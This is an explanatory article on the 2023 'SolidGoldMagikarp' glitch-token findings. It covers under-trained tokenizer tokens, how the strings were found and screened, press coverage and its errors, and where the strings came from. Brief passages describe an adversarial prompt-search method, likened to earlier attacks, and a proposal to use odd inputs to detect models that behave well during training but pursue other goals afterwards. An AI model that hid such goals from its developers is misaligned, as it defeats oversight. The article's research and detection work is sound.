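# Press coverage and influence of Jessica Rumbelow's SolidGoldMagikarp findings

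## What Rumbelow and Watkins found in January 2023

" SolidGoldMagikarp" is the best known of the glitch tokens, strings that made OpenAI's language models behave abnormally when they appeared in a prompt. When Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat it, ChatGPT output "distribute". They found this string and more than a hundred like it in January 2023 at SERI-MATS, a research programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported the finding on 5 February in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. A technical follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), came a day later. The technology press soon covered the story, and Vice published an interview. The programme's website lists Rumbelow as Jessica Cooper and credits the original post to Cooper and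 Watkins.

### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, chunks that range from a single character to a long word, and passes the model an index number for each one rather than its letters. The tokenizer that OpenAI built for GPT-2 and kept for GPT-3 has 50,257 tokens. Common words have their own token, usually with the preceding space included, while rarer words are split into several tokens.

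Byte-pair encoding, the method behind this vocabulary, chooses tokens automatically. It starts from the smallest units, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in sample text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. A username that appears often enough in the sample gets a token just as "house" does, and the intermediate pieces stay in the vocabulary. This is why "GoldMagikarp" is token 42202 and " SolidGoldMagikarp", with its leading space, is token 43453.

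Developers train the model itself afterwards, often on different text. The model stores an embedding for each token, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in GPT-J, a later open model that uses the same tokenizer. Training adjusts these numbers as the model gets better at predicting the next token. Tokens with related meanings end up with similar embeddings, so researchers treat embeddings as points in a space and measure the distances between them. To predict the next token, the model uses another table of numbers to turn its internal result into a score for each token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for more probable tokens.

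### How the strings turned up

Rumbelow and Watkins came across the faulty tokens while working on a method for interpretability, the study of what a trained model has learned and how it produces its outputs. With an image classifier, a researcher can start from random pixels and adjust them until the "goldfish" score is as high as possible. The resulting picture shows what the network has learned to detect. Rumbelow and Watkins wanted to do the same for text by choosing an output and searching for the prompt that most reliably produces it. Because tokens, unlike pixels, cannot change gradually, they searched among embeddings instead and kept the search close to the embeddings of real tokens. They presented this as a new method for language models, though a commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* pointed to attacks of the same kind published in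 2019.

The search works only because related tokens lie near one another. Rumbelow and Watkins had established this with k-means, which sorts points into clusters and finds the centre of each. To see what a cluster was about, they looked up the real token nearest its centre. Run after run, they got the same few strings, such as " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and " SolidGoldMagikarp", instead of a typical member of the cluster. The string rarely belonged to the cluster at all.

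Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the embeddings closest to zero. They then guessed that the tokens sat near the centroid, the average position of the whole vocabulary, which held in two of the three models they examined. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the fifth-closest token to the centroid, excluding the dummy tokens that pad the vocabulary. Its distance is about 0.063, against an average of 1.003. GPT-2 small shows the same pattern. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model of that family, the anomalous tokens are as far from the centroid as any token.

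A web search for the strings produced nothing substantial, so the pair asked ChatGPT about them. ChatGPT rendered " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception". It rendered " Smartstocks" as "Followers" and, a couple of weeks later, as "406". With most of the others, ChatGPT stopped after the opening quotation mark.

The failures come from the token rather than the letters it spells, as an exchange about "rawdownload" in the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp II* shows. Directly after a quotation mark, the string is token 30905, and ChatGPT failed on it. If a space comes first, the tokenizer splits the string into two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download", and the problem disappears.

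### Screening the whole vocabulary

ChatGPT didn't let users control its settings and changed from day to day, so Rumbelow and Watkins moved to davinci-instruct-beta, an early version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They set its temperature to 0, which should make a model always pick its most probable next token and so give the same answer every time. They wrote twelve versions of a polite request to repeat a string, varying only the wording and quotation marks.

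Rumbelow and Watkins then put all 50,257 tokens through requests of this kind. They used a pattern match that ignored capitals and quotation marks to rule out every token the model had repeated properly, which left a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to copy each list as accurately as possible. This left 374 tokens, which they divided into about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones, which they set aside, are mostly word fragments that seldom stand alone. For example, ChatGPT turned "bsite" into "website", "ignty" into "sovereignty" and "ysics" into "physics". Their published list has 141 entries because they added a few after first posting 133.

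These counts are approximate, so it is safer to say "more than a hundred" than "exactly 133". Rumbelow and Watkins describe their search as somewhat ad hoc and their definition of "weird" as fuzzy, and two tokens, " Leilan" and "aterasu", appear both in the final list of 141 and among the 241. The search would also have missed any token that broke only ChatGPT, because they tried a token on ChatGPT only if davinci-instruct-beta had trouble copying it.

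### Which model gave which replies

Most of the replies that made the finding famous came from models other than ChatGPT. ChatGPT failed in fairly dull ways, by stalling, substituting an unrelated word, or cutting a long string short at the first faulty token.

The theatrical replies came from davinci-instruct-beta. It often evaded the request ("I can't hear you", "I don't understand"), sometimes on what looked like security grounds ("You are not authorized to access this information"). It answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk", and it answered a row of question marks and hyphens with something cruder. It also spelled out unrequested words letter by letter, such as "nothing is fair in this world of madness" in reply to " petertodd". It could answer one glitch token with another, as when the Japanese string "龍喚士" yielded " Dragonbound". It answered " Dragonbound" with the single word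 "Deity" under all twelve wordings of the request.

Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of many thousands of completions contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the models could repeat without trouble. Why it appeared remains unexplained. A commenter suggested that some of the training text had passed through software that trims words to their stems. That might explain why " newcom" is a token, but not why it appeared in answers to requests about Kerbal Space Program variables. GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of this pattern.

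Neither of those models had been trained to follow instructions, so asking them to repeat a string was a poor test. They mostly produced bland non-answers, though GPT-2 XL occasionally produced something more dramatic, such as "I am the one who is the most powerful in the world". For a fairer comparison, Rumbelow and Watkins wrote prompts that gave three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a fourth string for the model to copy. They tested 85 anomalous tokens this way, along with 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings.

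| Model | Same embeddings for input and output? | Where the anomalous tokens lie | Anomalous tokens copied | Words copied | Nonsense copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Yes | Near the centroid | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | Yes | Far from the centroid | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | No | Near the centroid | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The last column matters most. GPT-J copied every nonsense string but failed on four-fifths of the anomalous tokens, so unfamiliarity with the whole string cannot by itself explain the failures. A tokenizer splits a nonsense string into small, common pieces that all appeared in the model's training data, but it keeps " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token.

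### Why it happens

Rumbelow and Watkins offered what they called a "possible, partial explanation", and in outline it has become the accepted one. It goes like this:

1. OpenAI built the tokenizer from scraped web text in which certain strings were very frequent, and each of those strings got a token.
2. It trained the models on more carefully selected text, in which some of those strings hardly occurred.
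3. The embeddings of those tokens therefore received little or no useful adjustment. Researchers now call them under-trained tokens.
4. When such a token appears in a prompt, the model has to continue from a list of numbers that training never tied to any meaning, and the continuation can be almost anything.
5. The output side suffers separately. Training lowers the score of every token that is not the right next one, and a token that is never the right one only ever goes down. Hence the model can hardly produce the string even when it stands in the prompt.

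In February 2023 the evidence for the first two steps was mostly how the strings looked. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "inventoryQuantity" look like code from shopping sites, and others look like game logs or usernames. Readers soon traced several of the names to a Reddit forum devoted to counting. Leftover fragments were also consistent with these steps. " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" are tokens 42089 and 42090, and if the shorter string almost never occurs outside the longer one, the merging process leaves a token that is almost never used.

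Land and Bartolo, two researchers at the AI company Cohere, published better evidence a year later in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). They used the embeddings of many open models to pick out suspect tokens, then prompted each model to repeat them. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it even a 1% probability. Models that share a tokenizer differ widely on this test. Among those that use GPT-2's tokenizer, GPT-2 Medium has 49 confirmed tokens, GPT-2 XL has 67 and GPT-J has 200. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed in GPT-J but not in either GPT-2 model. Land and Bartolo attribute the difference to GPT-J's training text being less similar to the text used to build the tokenizer.

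By contrast, GPT-NeoX, another open model, was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer, and it has only 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo reuses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer with other training data and has 178. These models differ in more than their data, so the comparison is not conclusive on its own. But OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could check this more directly by counting how often each token occurs in it. The counts closely track the signs of under-training across the whole range of frequencies.

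The cause also persists. *From Where Words Come* (2026) finds that 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a model for programming code, are variable names or parts of them. The paper attributes this to tokenizers that fit too closely to a few large code repositories.

In 2023, a commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* offered another explanation. GPT-2 uses a single table of embeddings both to read tokens and to score them as outputs. In such a model, the constant downward push on the scores of unused tokens also shifts their input embeddings into positions unrelated to meaning. The commenter believed that GPT-3 kept the two tables separate, and expected the clustering results to be an artefact of GPT-2. Checking this required a model with GPT-2's tokenizer and separate tables, and another commenter suggested GPT-J.

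GPT-J contradicts the prediction. It has the same anomalous tokens, clustered tightly around the centroid, and copies them no better than GPT-2 small does, so neither effect requires a shared table. A shared table also doesn't determine where the tokens end up, since both GPT-2 models in the table above share embeddings and their anomalous tokens lie at opposite extremes. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the models had started training from different initial values, which untouched embeddings would keep. The comment's explanation of how a model learns never to output a token still holds, with or without a shared table. It refines the under-training account more than it competes with it.

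The other proposal was hubness, the tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few points to be the nearest neighbours of many others. One commenter passed on a colleague's view that hubness fully explained the finding, and cited a music-retrieval system that kept returning the same Joni Mitchell song for no apparent reason. The LessWrong user justin_dan said more precisely that, under certain assumptions, hubs should also be the points close to the centroid.

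Hubness probably explains how the pair found the anomalous tokens. They had noticed that these tokens seemed close to nearly everything, which is what a hub is, and hubs would appear near many cluster centres. But hubness does not explain the replies, because a central position is neither sufficient nor necessary to make the model fail on a token. In GPT-2 XL, the tokens nearest the centroid are ordinary words such as " It", " That" and " There", and the model still failed on about half of the anomalous tokens, which are at the far edge.

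None of these accounts explains why " SolidGoldMagikarp" should become "distribute" rather than some other word. Under-training explains why an error occurs, but the word produced instead depends on the model's weights, which OpenAI had not published for GPT-3.

### Different answers at temperature 0

The model's responses also varied unexpectedly. At temperature 0, the same prompt containing " guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors were responsible. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so a long calculation can accumulate tiny errors. These normally make no difference, because one candidate for the next token is far more probable than the rest. If a glitch token makes several candidates almost equally probable, a tiny error can decide which one the model picks. Once one word differs,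 the rest of the sentence changes too.

A commenter replied that OpenAI's service also gave varying answers at temperature 0 on ordinary prompts, with the probability of a likely token shifting by around 1% from one call to the next. Glitch tokens could still make varying answers more common, because a 1% shift changes the answer only when the leading candidates are that close, and glitch tokens may produce more such near-ties. But low precision cannot fully explain the variation. As another commenter objected, the same calculation ought to round the same way every time, so something else must vary as well, perhaps the hardware that handles each request. Varying answers at temperature 0 are therefore weak evidence that a token is faulty, and the model's failure to copy the token is much stronger evidence.

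## Press coverage in February 2023

The technology press picked up the story about three days after it appeared on LessWrong. Rumbelow and Watkins posted their findings there on Sunday 5 February 2023 and added a follow-up the next day. On Wednesday 8 February, Watkins tweeted that several of the strings were the names of Reddit users who were counting towards infinity together. Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* quotes that tweet, and other outlets then credited Vice.

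Vice probably published the article the same day, Wednesday 8 February. The text dates the tweet to "Wednesday morning", and Felton's (2023) *Entering These "Unspeakable" Words Makes ChatGPT Act Strangely, Researchers Find*, published by the popular-science site IFLScience on Thursday 9 February, credited Vice. The date is uncertain because Vice later added material from the researchers, which may include the tweet. The Japanese news site Gigazine ran the story on 10 February. The technology site Futurism published Landymore's *Entering These “Unspeakable” Words Breaks ChatGPT*. It must date from before about 14 February, because Landymore could still make ChatGPT fail, which was no longer possible after that.

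Some readers learned of the finding from Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten rather than from the press. Alexander included it as item 22 in the February links post. A blogger at New Savanna saw the item in the morning's email on 9 February and immediately tried the string in ChatGPT (*ChatGPT goes wild! Is “SolidGoldMagikarp” the new “42”?*, 2023). In a brief summary, Alexander wrote that GPT's embedding space has a few unusual tokens at its centre and that GPT treats one of them as the word "distribute". Alexander did not mention the insults, which Vice, IFLScience and Futurism all included.

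### Vice's own tests and sources

Reporters at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, typed some of the strings into ChatGPT themselves. ChatGPT returned "TheNitromeFan" as "182" but returned "TheNitroFan" correctly. When they asked who TheNitromeFan was, ChatGPT replied that "182" was a number and not a person.

The test was small, but the near match served as a control. If ChatGPT were just bad at odd usernames, it should have failed on both. The two names look almost the same to a person, but the tokenizer had a single, faulty token for one and split the other into several tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins told Vice that they had seen the same thing when they changed one letter of a string or its capitalization.

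The reporters said the failure occurred even when they left out the leading space in the token " TheNitromeFan". But any request that mentions TheNitromeFan mid-sentence includes that space anyway. Without a space, the name may still break into pieces that include "Nitrome", which is also on the list of anomalous tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins published.

Vice reached the two researchers and, through Reddit, the user TheNitromeFan, who was amused that a "supposedly near-perfect AI" could malfunction over one word, and more surprised by how many friends and strangers had got in touch about it. Vice also described a comment on the LessWrong post from someone who claimed to own another of the names, "TPPStreamerBot". OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

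The only AI researchers Vice quoted were Rumbelow and Watkins, who had made the discovery, so the article included no independent assessment of their explanation. OpenAI, which had the relevant data, did not comment. The two researchers told Vice that they couldn't connect particular tokens with particular reactions without seeing the data behind the model.

### What Rumbelow and Watkins told Vice

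Rumbelow gave Vice the same probable cause as the original post, a mismatch between the "quite raw data" behind the tokenizer and the more curated text used to train the model. "So maybe the model has never really seen these tokens," she said, "and so it doesn't know what to do with them."

Rumbelow added that this "doesn't really fully explain the extent of the weirdness". Her caveat was fair, since the mismatch does not explain particular replies such as "182" or an insult.

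Rumbelow's wider concern was reliability. The pair wanted to know why models behave unpredictably, and "particularly concerningly", after developers have explicitly trained them to do otherwise. For example, OpenAI had trained the pair's main test model, davinci-instruct-beta, to follow instructions, but it failed to repeat a word. Rumbelow asked how developers could make sure that models are safe "across the board" and don't do "completely unexpected, dangerous things" when something strange comes up. (Vice printed "if they get some weird output", though "input" makes more sense.) Reddit usernames were one kind of input that the developers had apparently not anticipated, and there would be others.

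Watkins argued that even if OpenAI patched the fault within days, the underlying problem would remain, because "we don't have the wisdom to deal with this technology". Watkins hoped people would realise that the apparent experts didn't understand what they were dealing with, and that this realisation might "put the cultural brakes on a bit".

The two positions are compatible. Rumbelow described a research problem for people who build and study models, which would be worth solving however fast the field moved. Watkins was instead appealing to public opinion, and his case for slowing down depends on whether the ignorance exposed by this fault is general and dangerous enough to justify it. The interview contains little support for this, and Watkins made the point tentatively, with more than one "maybe".

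### How IFLScience and Futurism retold the story

Felton credited Vice but took most of the IFLScience article from the LessWrong post. The article quotes the post's explanation at length, including the admission that Rumbelow and Watkins had no good argument for why the tokens should cluster near the centroid. Felton added a helpful example of tokens, showing that GPT reads the phrase "feels like I'm wearing nothing at all" as nine numbers, starting with 5,036 and 1,424. The article presents the findings as a curiosity about a chatbot and includes nothing from the Vice interview about reliability or slowing down.

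Landymore's article for Futurism relied almost entirely on quotations from Vice and presented the story as a warning. Landymore put Watkins's remark about "rushing ahead" under the headline and ended with Watkins calling the situation dangerous, but omitted the hesitant phrases about cultural brakes. The article quoted Rumbelow on the probable cause but left out the admission, which came immediately afterward, that this explanation was incomplete. It also left out Rumbelow's remarks on reliability, so it included only Watkins's argument from the Vice interview and used Rumbelow only to explain the bug.

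When Landymore ran a new test and asked ChatGPT about "SolidGoldMagikarp", it explained the word "disperse", where Rumbelow and Watkins had got "distribute". "TheNitromeFan" again produced "182", which ChatGPT suggested could be an age, a postal code or part of the name of the band Blink-182. Two newsrooms had now reproduced ChatGPT's failures. The switch to a synonym suggests that ChatGPT was treating "SolidGoldMagikarp" as something with a meaning close to "distribute", and not swapping it for one fixed word.

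Vice's article also reached people with no particular interest in language models. Kim Holburn forwarded its opening to Link, a mailing list hosted by the Australian National University, in a message titled *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*. By 10 February another subscriber, Roger Clarke, had recalled a time when programmers "actually had a reasonable idea of what they were doing". A week later, David Lochrin (2023), replying under the same title, agreed and moved on to the poor documentation of LibreOffice, a free office suite. These readers took the story as another example of careless software engineering, though neither Rumbelow nor Watkins had suggested this.

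The known coverage appeared in the technology and popular-science press and drew largely on one interview and one forum post. There is no known report by a major newspaper or broadcaster, and no other known press interview that Rumbelow gave about the finding in 2023.

### How accurate the coverage was

Vice's full headline, which ended "And Nobody Is Sure Why", made the fault sound more mysterious than it was. Rumbelow gives a likely cause in the same article, the LessWrong post had a section on it from the start, and later research has supported it. The headline was accurate about individual replies, since nobody could say why ChatGPT had settled on "distribute". Felton also overstated the mystery, writing that the team was "no nearer figuring out what was going on" a few paragraphs before quoting the team's explanation.

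A more serious error was to credit ChatGPT with replies from davinci-instruct-beta. Vice did this in its second paragraph, which said ChatGPT responded with "evasion, insults, bizarre humor, pronunciation". Those categories come from the table in which Rumbelow and Watkins had mainly collected davinci-instruct-beta's output. In the next paragraph, Vice correctly attributed "You're a jerk" to an earlier model. Landymore copied the list of categories but left out the correct attribution.

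Felton's IFLScience article didn't distinguish between the models. It describes a single "bot" that says "you are a banana", spells out "nothing is fair in this world of madness" and calls the user an idiot. The picture caption attributes the line about madness to "Chat GPT-3", a product that did not exist. A reader who tried these prompts on ChatGPT that week would most likely have got a stalled sentence or an unrelated word.

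The original post made it easy to attribute the insults to ChatGPT by mistake. Its summary describes a failure mode "for GPT", and its table lists "distribute", the reply already familiar from ChatGPT, alongside the stranger ones. But the text just above the table identifies the model as davinci-instruct-beta and gives the reason for using it. The error matters because the public was using ChatGPT, and OpenAI had put much more work into making it polite, so an insult from it would have been a failure of that work. The older model was available only through OpenAI's developer tools, and its insults were weaker evidence about ChatGPT.

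Vice and Futurism reported trying the strings only on ChatGPT, so their tests confirmed its duller failures but none of the insults. Watkins later recalled at least one person online suggesting that the pair had made up their results. According to *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (Watkins, 2024), this was not a worry at the time because anyone could run the same prompts in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for testing its models.

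One error in the coverage came from Watkins, who told Vice that the model had replied to "StreamerBot" with "you're a fucking idiot". In the post's table, the reply to "StreamerBot" is "You're a jerk", and the cruder insult is the reply to "?????-?????-". Vice printed both versions of the "StreamerBot" reply without comment. The model's answers to "StreamerBot" did vary, so it could have given the stronger insult on some occasion, but Watkins's 2024 account agrees with the table on both strings. Watkins almost certainly misremembered the reply in the interview. Felton, working from the post, matched the insult to the right string.

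The remaining errors are minor, though some of them show how the articles depended on one another or on the post:

- Vice called SERI-MATS a "research group", and it remained a group in both IFLScience and Futurism. It was a training programme.
- Vice wrote that the pair had been studying prompts for ChatGPT. Their method works on a model's embeddings, so they needed models whose embeddings were public, and ChatGPT's were not.
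- Felton placed the anomalous tokens near the centre of the set used by GPT-2 and GPT-3. Rumbelow and Watkins could not measure this in GPT-3, because OpenAI had not published its embeddings.
- Felton had the bot repeating "you are not a robot" and "you are a banana" over and over. These were alternative answers to the same prompt, each of which came up about half the time.

The most quoted reply, "nothing is fair in this world of madness", was less consistent than the coverage implied. According to Watkins, in early 2023 the prompt behind it produced that sentence about half the time, and a capital N followed by a long run of lowercase n's the other half.

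### The apparent patch of 14 February

On 14 February, nine days after the original post, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note at the top: "ChatGPT appears to have been patched!" ChatGPT could now repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". The older models in the Playground, particularly davinci-instruct-beta, behaved as strangely as before.

A patch by OpenAI was a natural guess, because interest in the story was near its height and Watkins had already raised the possibility of a quick fix with Vice. If the guess was right, OpenAI had acted within a week because of the coverage, even though it had not answered Vice's questions.

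Watkins came to doubt this, and in the 2024 retrospective thinks it more likely that OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT, within a day of that date, with one that used a different tokenizer, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. That tokenizer does not encode " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token, so the change would have removed the fault even if nobody had set out to fix it.

The breadth of the change favours Watkins's second explanation. When ChatGPT got better at repeating the strings, its poems about " petertodd", which had been peculiar, also became bland. A filter aimed at requests for repetition would not have changed the poems, whereas a new vocabulary changes how the model reads the string in every context. The timing also favours this explanation, since OpenAI could hardly have prepared a model with a new vocabulary in nine days. The Playground models still behaved oddly,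 but this is consistent with both explanations, because a patch to ChatGPT alone would also have left them unchanged. Watkins presents the switch only as likely, but if it happened, the events of 14 February are not evidence that the press coverage influenced OpenAI.

The older model, davinci-instruct-beta, also changed. When Watkins reran the prompts in late 2023, it answered "?????-?????-" with the insult only about 3% of the time. In the other 97% it repeated the string correctly, which Watkins had believed GPT-3 could not do. Watkins doubted that OpenAI had made this change because of the glitch tokens. OpenAI withdrew all the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, so nobody outside the company can now check the replies that the press quoted.

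## How readers tested the tokens and traced their origins

A few people discussed " SolidGoldMagikarp" on Twitter before Rumbelow and Watkins published their LessWrong post. In a thread of 2 February 2023 about favourite tokens, one user chose it, credited another user, @nabla_theta, and suggested trying to make GPT-3 repeat it as a "fun exercise". The thread doesn't show who first noticed the failure, because Rumbelow and Watkins had been testing such strings since mid-January and others knew of the work. The LessWrong post quotes janus, a pseudonymous user of the site, on how "deranged" the instruction-following models became.

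A commenter linked to an older LessWrong post on GPT-2's embeddings, which had already found the cluster where many of these tokens lie. Its writer suspected the same mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model, and blamed web pages from the Nature Conservancy, the wedding retailer David's Bridal and a mobile game called Puzzle & Dragons. Rumbelow and Watkins went further by putting the strings into prompts and recording the output.

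### Identifying models by their mistakes

Another participant in the Twitter thread had used the failures to compare related models. When asked to repeat the token, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably produced "distribute", while text-davinci-002 reliably produced "disperse". OpenAI had made all three by further training the base model code-davinci-002, which often produced both words.

On 9 February janus and another LessWrong user, JDP, developed this into a method in *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*. A barely trained embedding keeps roughly its random starting values. A model that OpenAI builds on top of an existing one inherits those values and any chance resemblance they have to a real word's embedding. Models that started from separate random values should fail in unrelated ways.

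With the largest models, janus could see the match by reading the outputs. The smaller base models' outputs were too varied for a match to be visible, so janus compared probabilities instead. For each instruction-following model, janus found a token to which the model assigned a high probability when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", then looked up the probability each base model assigned to that token.

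| Instruction-following model | Favoured token | Its probability | Highest base model | Next highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | dis | 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32.04% | davinci, 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | dist | 99.84% | code-davinci-002, 32.74% | ada, 0.06% |
| text-curie-001 | Go | 11.91% | curie, 2.79% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| text-babbage-001 | An | 65.17% | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% |
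| text-ada-001 | Re | 24.43% | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% |
| text-davinci-001 | inc | 67.23% | babbage, 0.02% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | e | 22.75% | babbage, 0.07% | davinci, 0.06% |

The top two rows check the method, because people already knew which base model those two models came from. The curie match is also convincing, with a probability nearly 400 times that in any rival model. The ada match is weak, though janus reports similar results with other glitch tokens. For text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta, janus found no parent. One commenter wanted the technique's error rates measured on models of known ancestry before anyone relied on it, which seems right.

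The table may also explain why Futurism's reporter got "disperse" from ChatGPT, whereas Rumbelow and Watkins had got "distribute". The base model splits almost evenly between the two words, so a small change in ChatGPT or in the question could change which one appears.

JDP's larger purpose was to detect models that behave well throughout training but pursue other goals afterward. JDP hoped that responses to unfamiliar inputs would reveal such a model while it was still small, so that developers could stop the training run. A commenter who liked the idea pointed out that this experiment had distinguished models by differences in their starting values that were plausibly meaningless. JDP's plan needs a test that detects deception and is unaffected by those differences.

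### What readers could and couldn't reproduce

Most readers tried the strings on ChatGPT. One reported getting the substituted words and the replies that stopped at a quotation mark, but none of the insults, religious language, talk of security or ominous remarks. When this reader asked "What is 龍喚士?", ChatGPT requested more context, which looked like evasion. Asked to repeat the question, it returned "What is?", which showed that it had responded sensibly to a question with its subject missing.

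Another reader noticed that when ChatGPT dropped "ertodd" from a passage, it also dropped the comma that would have been left over. The reader described the tokens as hiding themselves. A more ordinary explanation is that the token gave the model nothing it could use, so the model wrote the sentence as if the token weren't there.

The reader who couldn't get the insults asked which prompts and model had produced them. The insults had come from davinci-instruct-beta, so the reader's result didn't contradict the original report. A screenshot of an insult is poor evidence unless it comes with the model's name, the exact prompt and the date. But the insults were real, and *′ petertodd’’s last stand* mentions that Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, reproduced the crudest one on YouTube. By late 2023, "nothing is fair in this world of madness" had also changed into a loop of "nothing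 is faire now that is".

Some apparent failures to replicate didn't test the token. A reader who had seen the story on Astral Codex Ten asked ChatGPT what would have happened if Paul Revere had shouted "two if by SolidGoldMagiKarp". ChatGPT repeated the name and discussed it without difficulty. But the reader had typed a capital K, which avoids the faulty token.

Other readers pushed further:

- One eventually got ChatGPT to output " Skydragon", and another later got davinci-instruct-beta to output " petertodd" over and over. The models could therefore produce the forbidden strings, but very rarely did.
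- One wrote a script that sent tokens one at a time to text-curie-001 and recorded every failure. It turned up "herical" and "oreAnd", neither of which belonged to the original cluster. Researchers later automated this kind of search properly.
- One reported that Bing's chatbot recognised SolidGoldMagikarp. That chatbot could search the web, so it may simply have found the coverage.

### Where the names came from

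Readers traced the best-known names within days. A commenter found " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " RandomRedditorWithNo", " Smartstocks" and " Adinida" together in a file on the code-sharing site GitHub. Others recognised the file as part of the "Hall of Counters", a leaderboard for r/counting, the Reddit forum whose members count upwards one post at a time. The leaderboard also included davidjl123, the user behind " davidjl". This origin is among the most certain, since TheNitromeFan confirmed it to Vice.

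It may also explain why ChatGPT turned " TheNitromeFan" into "182" and " Smartstocks" into "406". The commenter who found the file proposed that the names had appeared among numbers in the training text, so the model treated them as numbers. If so, the training text did contain the names, but only rarely. A later investigator tried to make GPT-2 count by prompting it with the names and couldn't, but GPT-2 is much smaller than the model behind ChatGPT.

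The creator of TPPStreamerBot explained in the comments that the bot copied messages from the owner of the Twitch Plays Pokémon stream to a live feed on Reddit. On the stream, viewers jointly controlled one game by typing commands into a chat. The creator had seen the bot's name in a model's output before, after typing an unrelated username into a text-completion website.

Greg Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, also joined the discussion, calling himself "one of the GPT3 basilisks". He is the source of " gmaxwell", and " petertodd" almost certainly refers to his friend and fellow developer Peter Todd, who uses that handle on Reddit and GitHub. It is less clear why the two names were frequent enough to become tokens. Maxwell guessed that harassment on Reddit had put them into the text used to build the tokenizer and that OpenAI had then filtered them out of the training data, but other commenters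 disputed this. Another reader noted that " petertodd" often appears online beside long cryptographic codes.

On 14 February, Watkins and Rumbelow collected these findings in a third post, on "glitch token archaeology", and added many of their own. They found "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and related tokens in the page code for an ivory or champagne dress on a shopping site, which fits the older guess about David's Bridal. They traced ten tokens to the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program and several more to Minecraft log files.

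Another group of tokens, including " Leilan", " Skydragon" and " Mechdragon", comes from the game Puzzle & Dragons. A LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, searched the fifth of the tokenizer's training text that is public and found garbled data dumps from the game. The Japanese token for "thirty-one" seems to belong to this group too. According to a commenter, the game once had a dungeon sponsored by the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, with puns on its 31 flavours.

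Much of the rest was guesswork based on web searches, and a string that appears on a website today may not have entered the vocabulary from there. Watkins first attributed " Pyrrha" to Puzzle & Dragons and later corrected this to the animated series *RWBY*. The pair gave up on tracing "practition" and had "no clue" about "?????-?????-".

The LessWrong user Lao Mein took " practition" as a challenge. In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024), Lao Mein claims to have found a cause or source for almost every token on the list by searching OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The token " practition" appears there only 13 times, mostly in misspellings. Like " TheNitrome", it is left over from the merging process, which used it to build " practitioner" and " practitioners".

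Lao Mein also used the tokens' index numbers. The tokenizer numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so tokens with nearby numbers may come from the same source. "natureconservancy" and "assetsadobe" are two places apart, and Lao Mein traces both to nature.org, the site of the American Nature Conservancy. Watkins and Rumbelow had pointed to the Canadian one instead. This is better evidence than a web search, but OpenWebText isn't the text that OpenAI used to build the tokenizer. The sources of "?????-" and "?????-?????-" are still unknown.

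In June 2023, Simon Willison reported in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 turned " davidjl" into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string probably comes from the username davidjl123, whose owner had made 163,477 posts on r/counting. GPT-4 uses OpenAI's newer vocabulary, so the name apparently had a token in both the old vocabulary and the new one.

### The " petertodd" posts

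Rumbelow co-wrote three of the fifteen posts listed on LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* page, all from February 2023, while Watkins wrote or co-wrote ten. The strangest of Watkins's posts concern " petertodd", the token that prompted the output "nothing is fair in this world of madness".

In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (April 2023), Watkins moved from asking models to repeat the token to asking for poems, stories and comparisons. When asked 250 times which character from the Bible was closest to " petertodd", davinci-instruct-beta named Satan 75 times and the Devil, Lucifer or the Antichrist another 37. When asked about *Doctor Who*, it picked the Master, the villain, 151 times out of 250. But text-davinci-003 preferred the biblical priest Melchizedek and C-3PO from *Star Wars*, so the association with villains depended on the model as much as on the token.

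Watkins used controls for another set of questions. When asked what you get by crossing " petertodd" with language, text-davinci-003 mentioned AI in about 35% of its answers, compared with about 4% for the invented name "petertogg" and 6% for " gmaxwell". This is the best evidence in the post that the token had some consistent association. Watkins reports no such controls for the counts of villains, so it's hard to tell how often davinci-instruct-beta would have picked Satan for any strange name.

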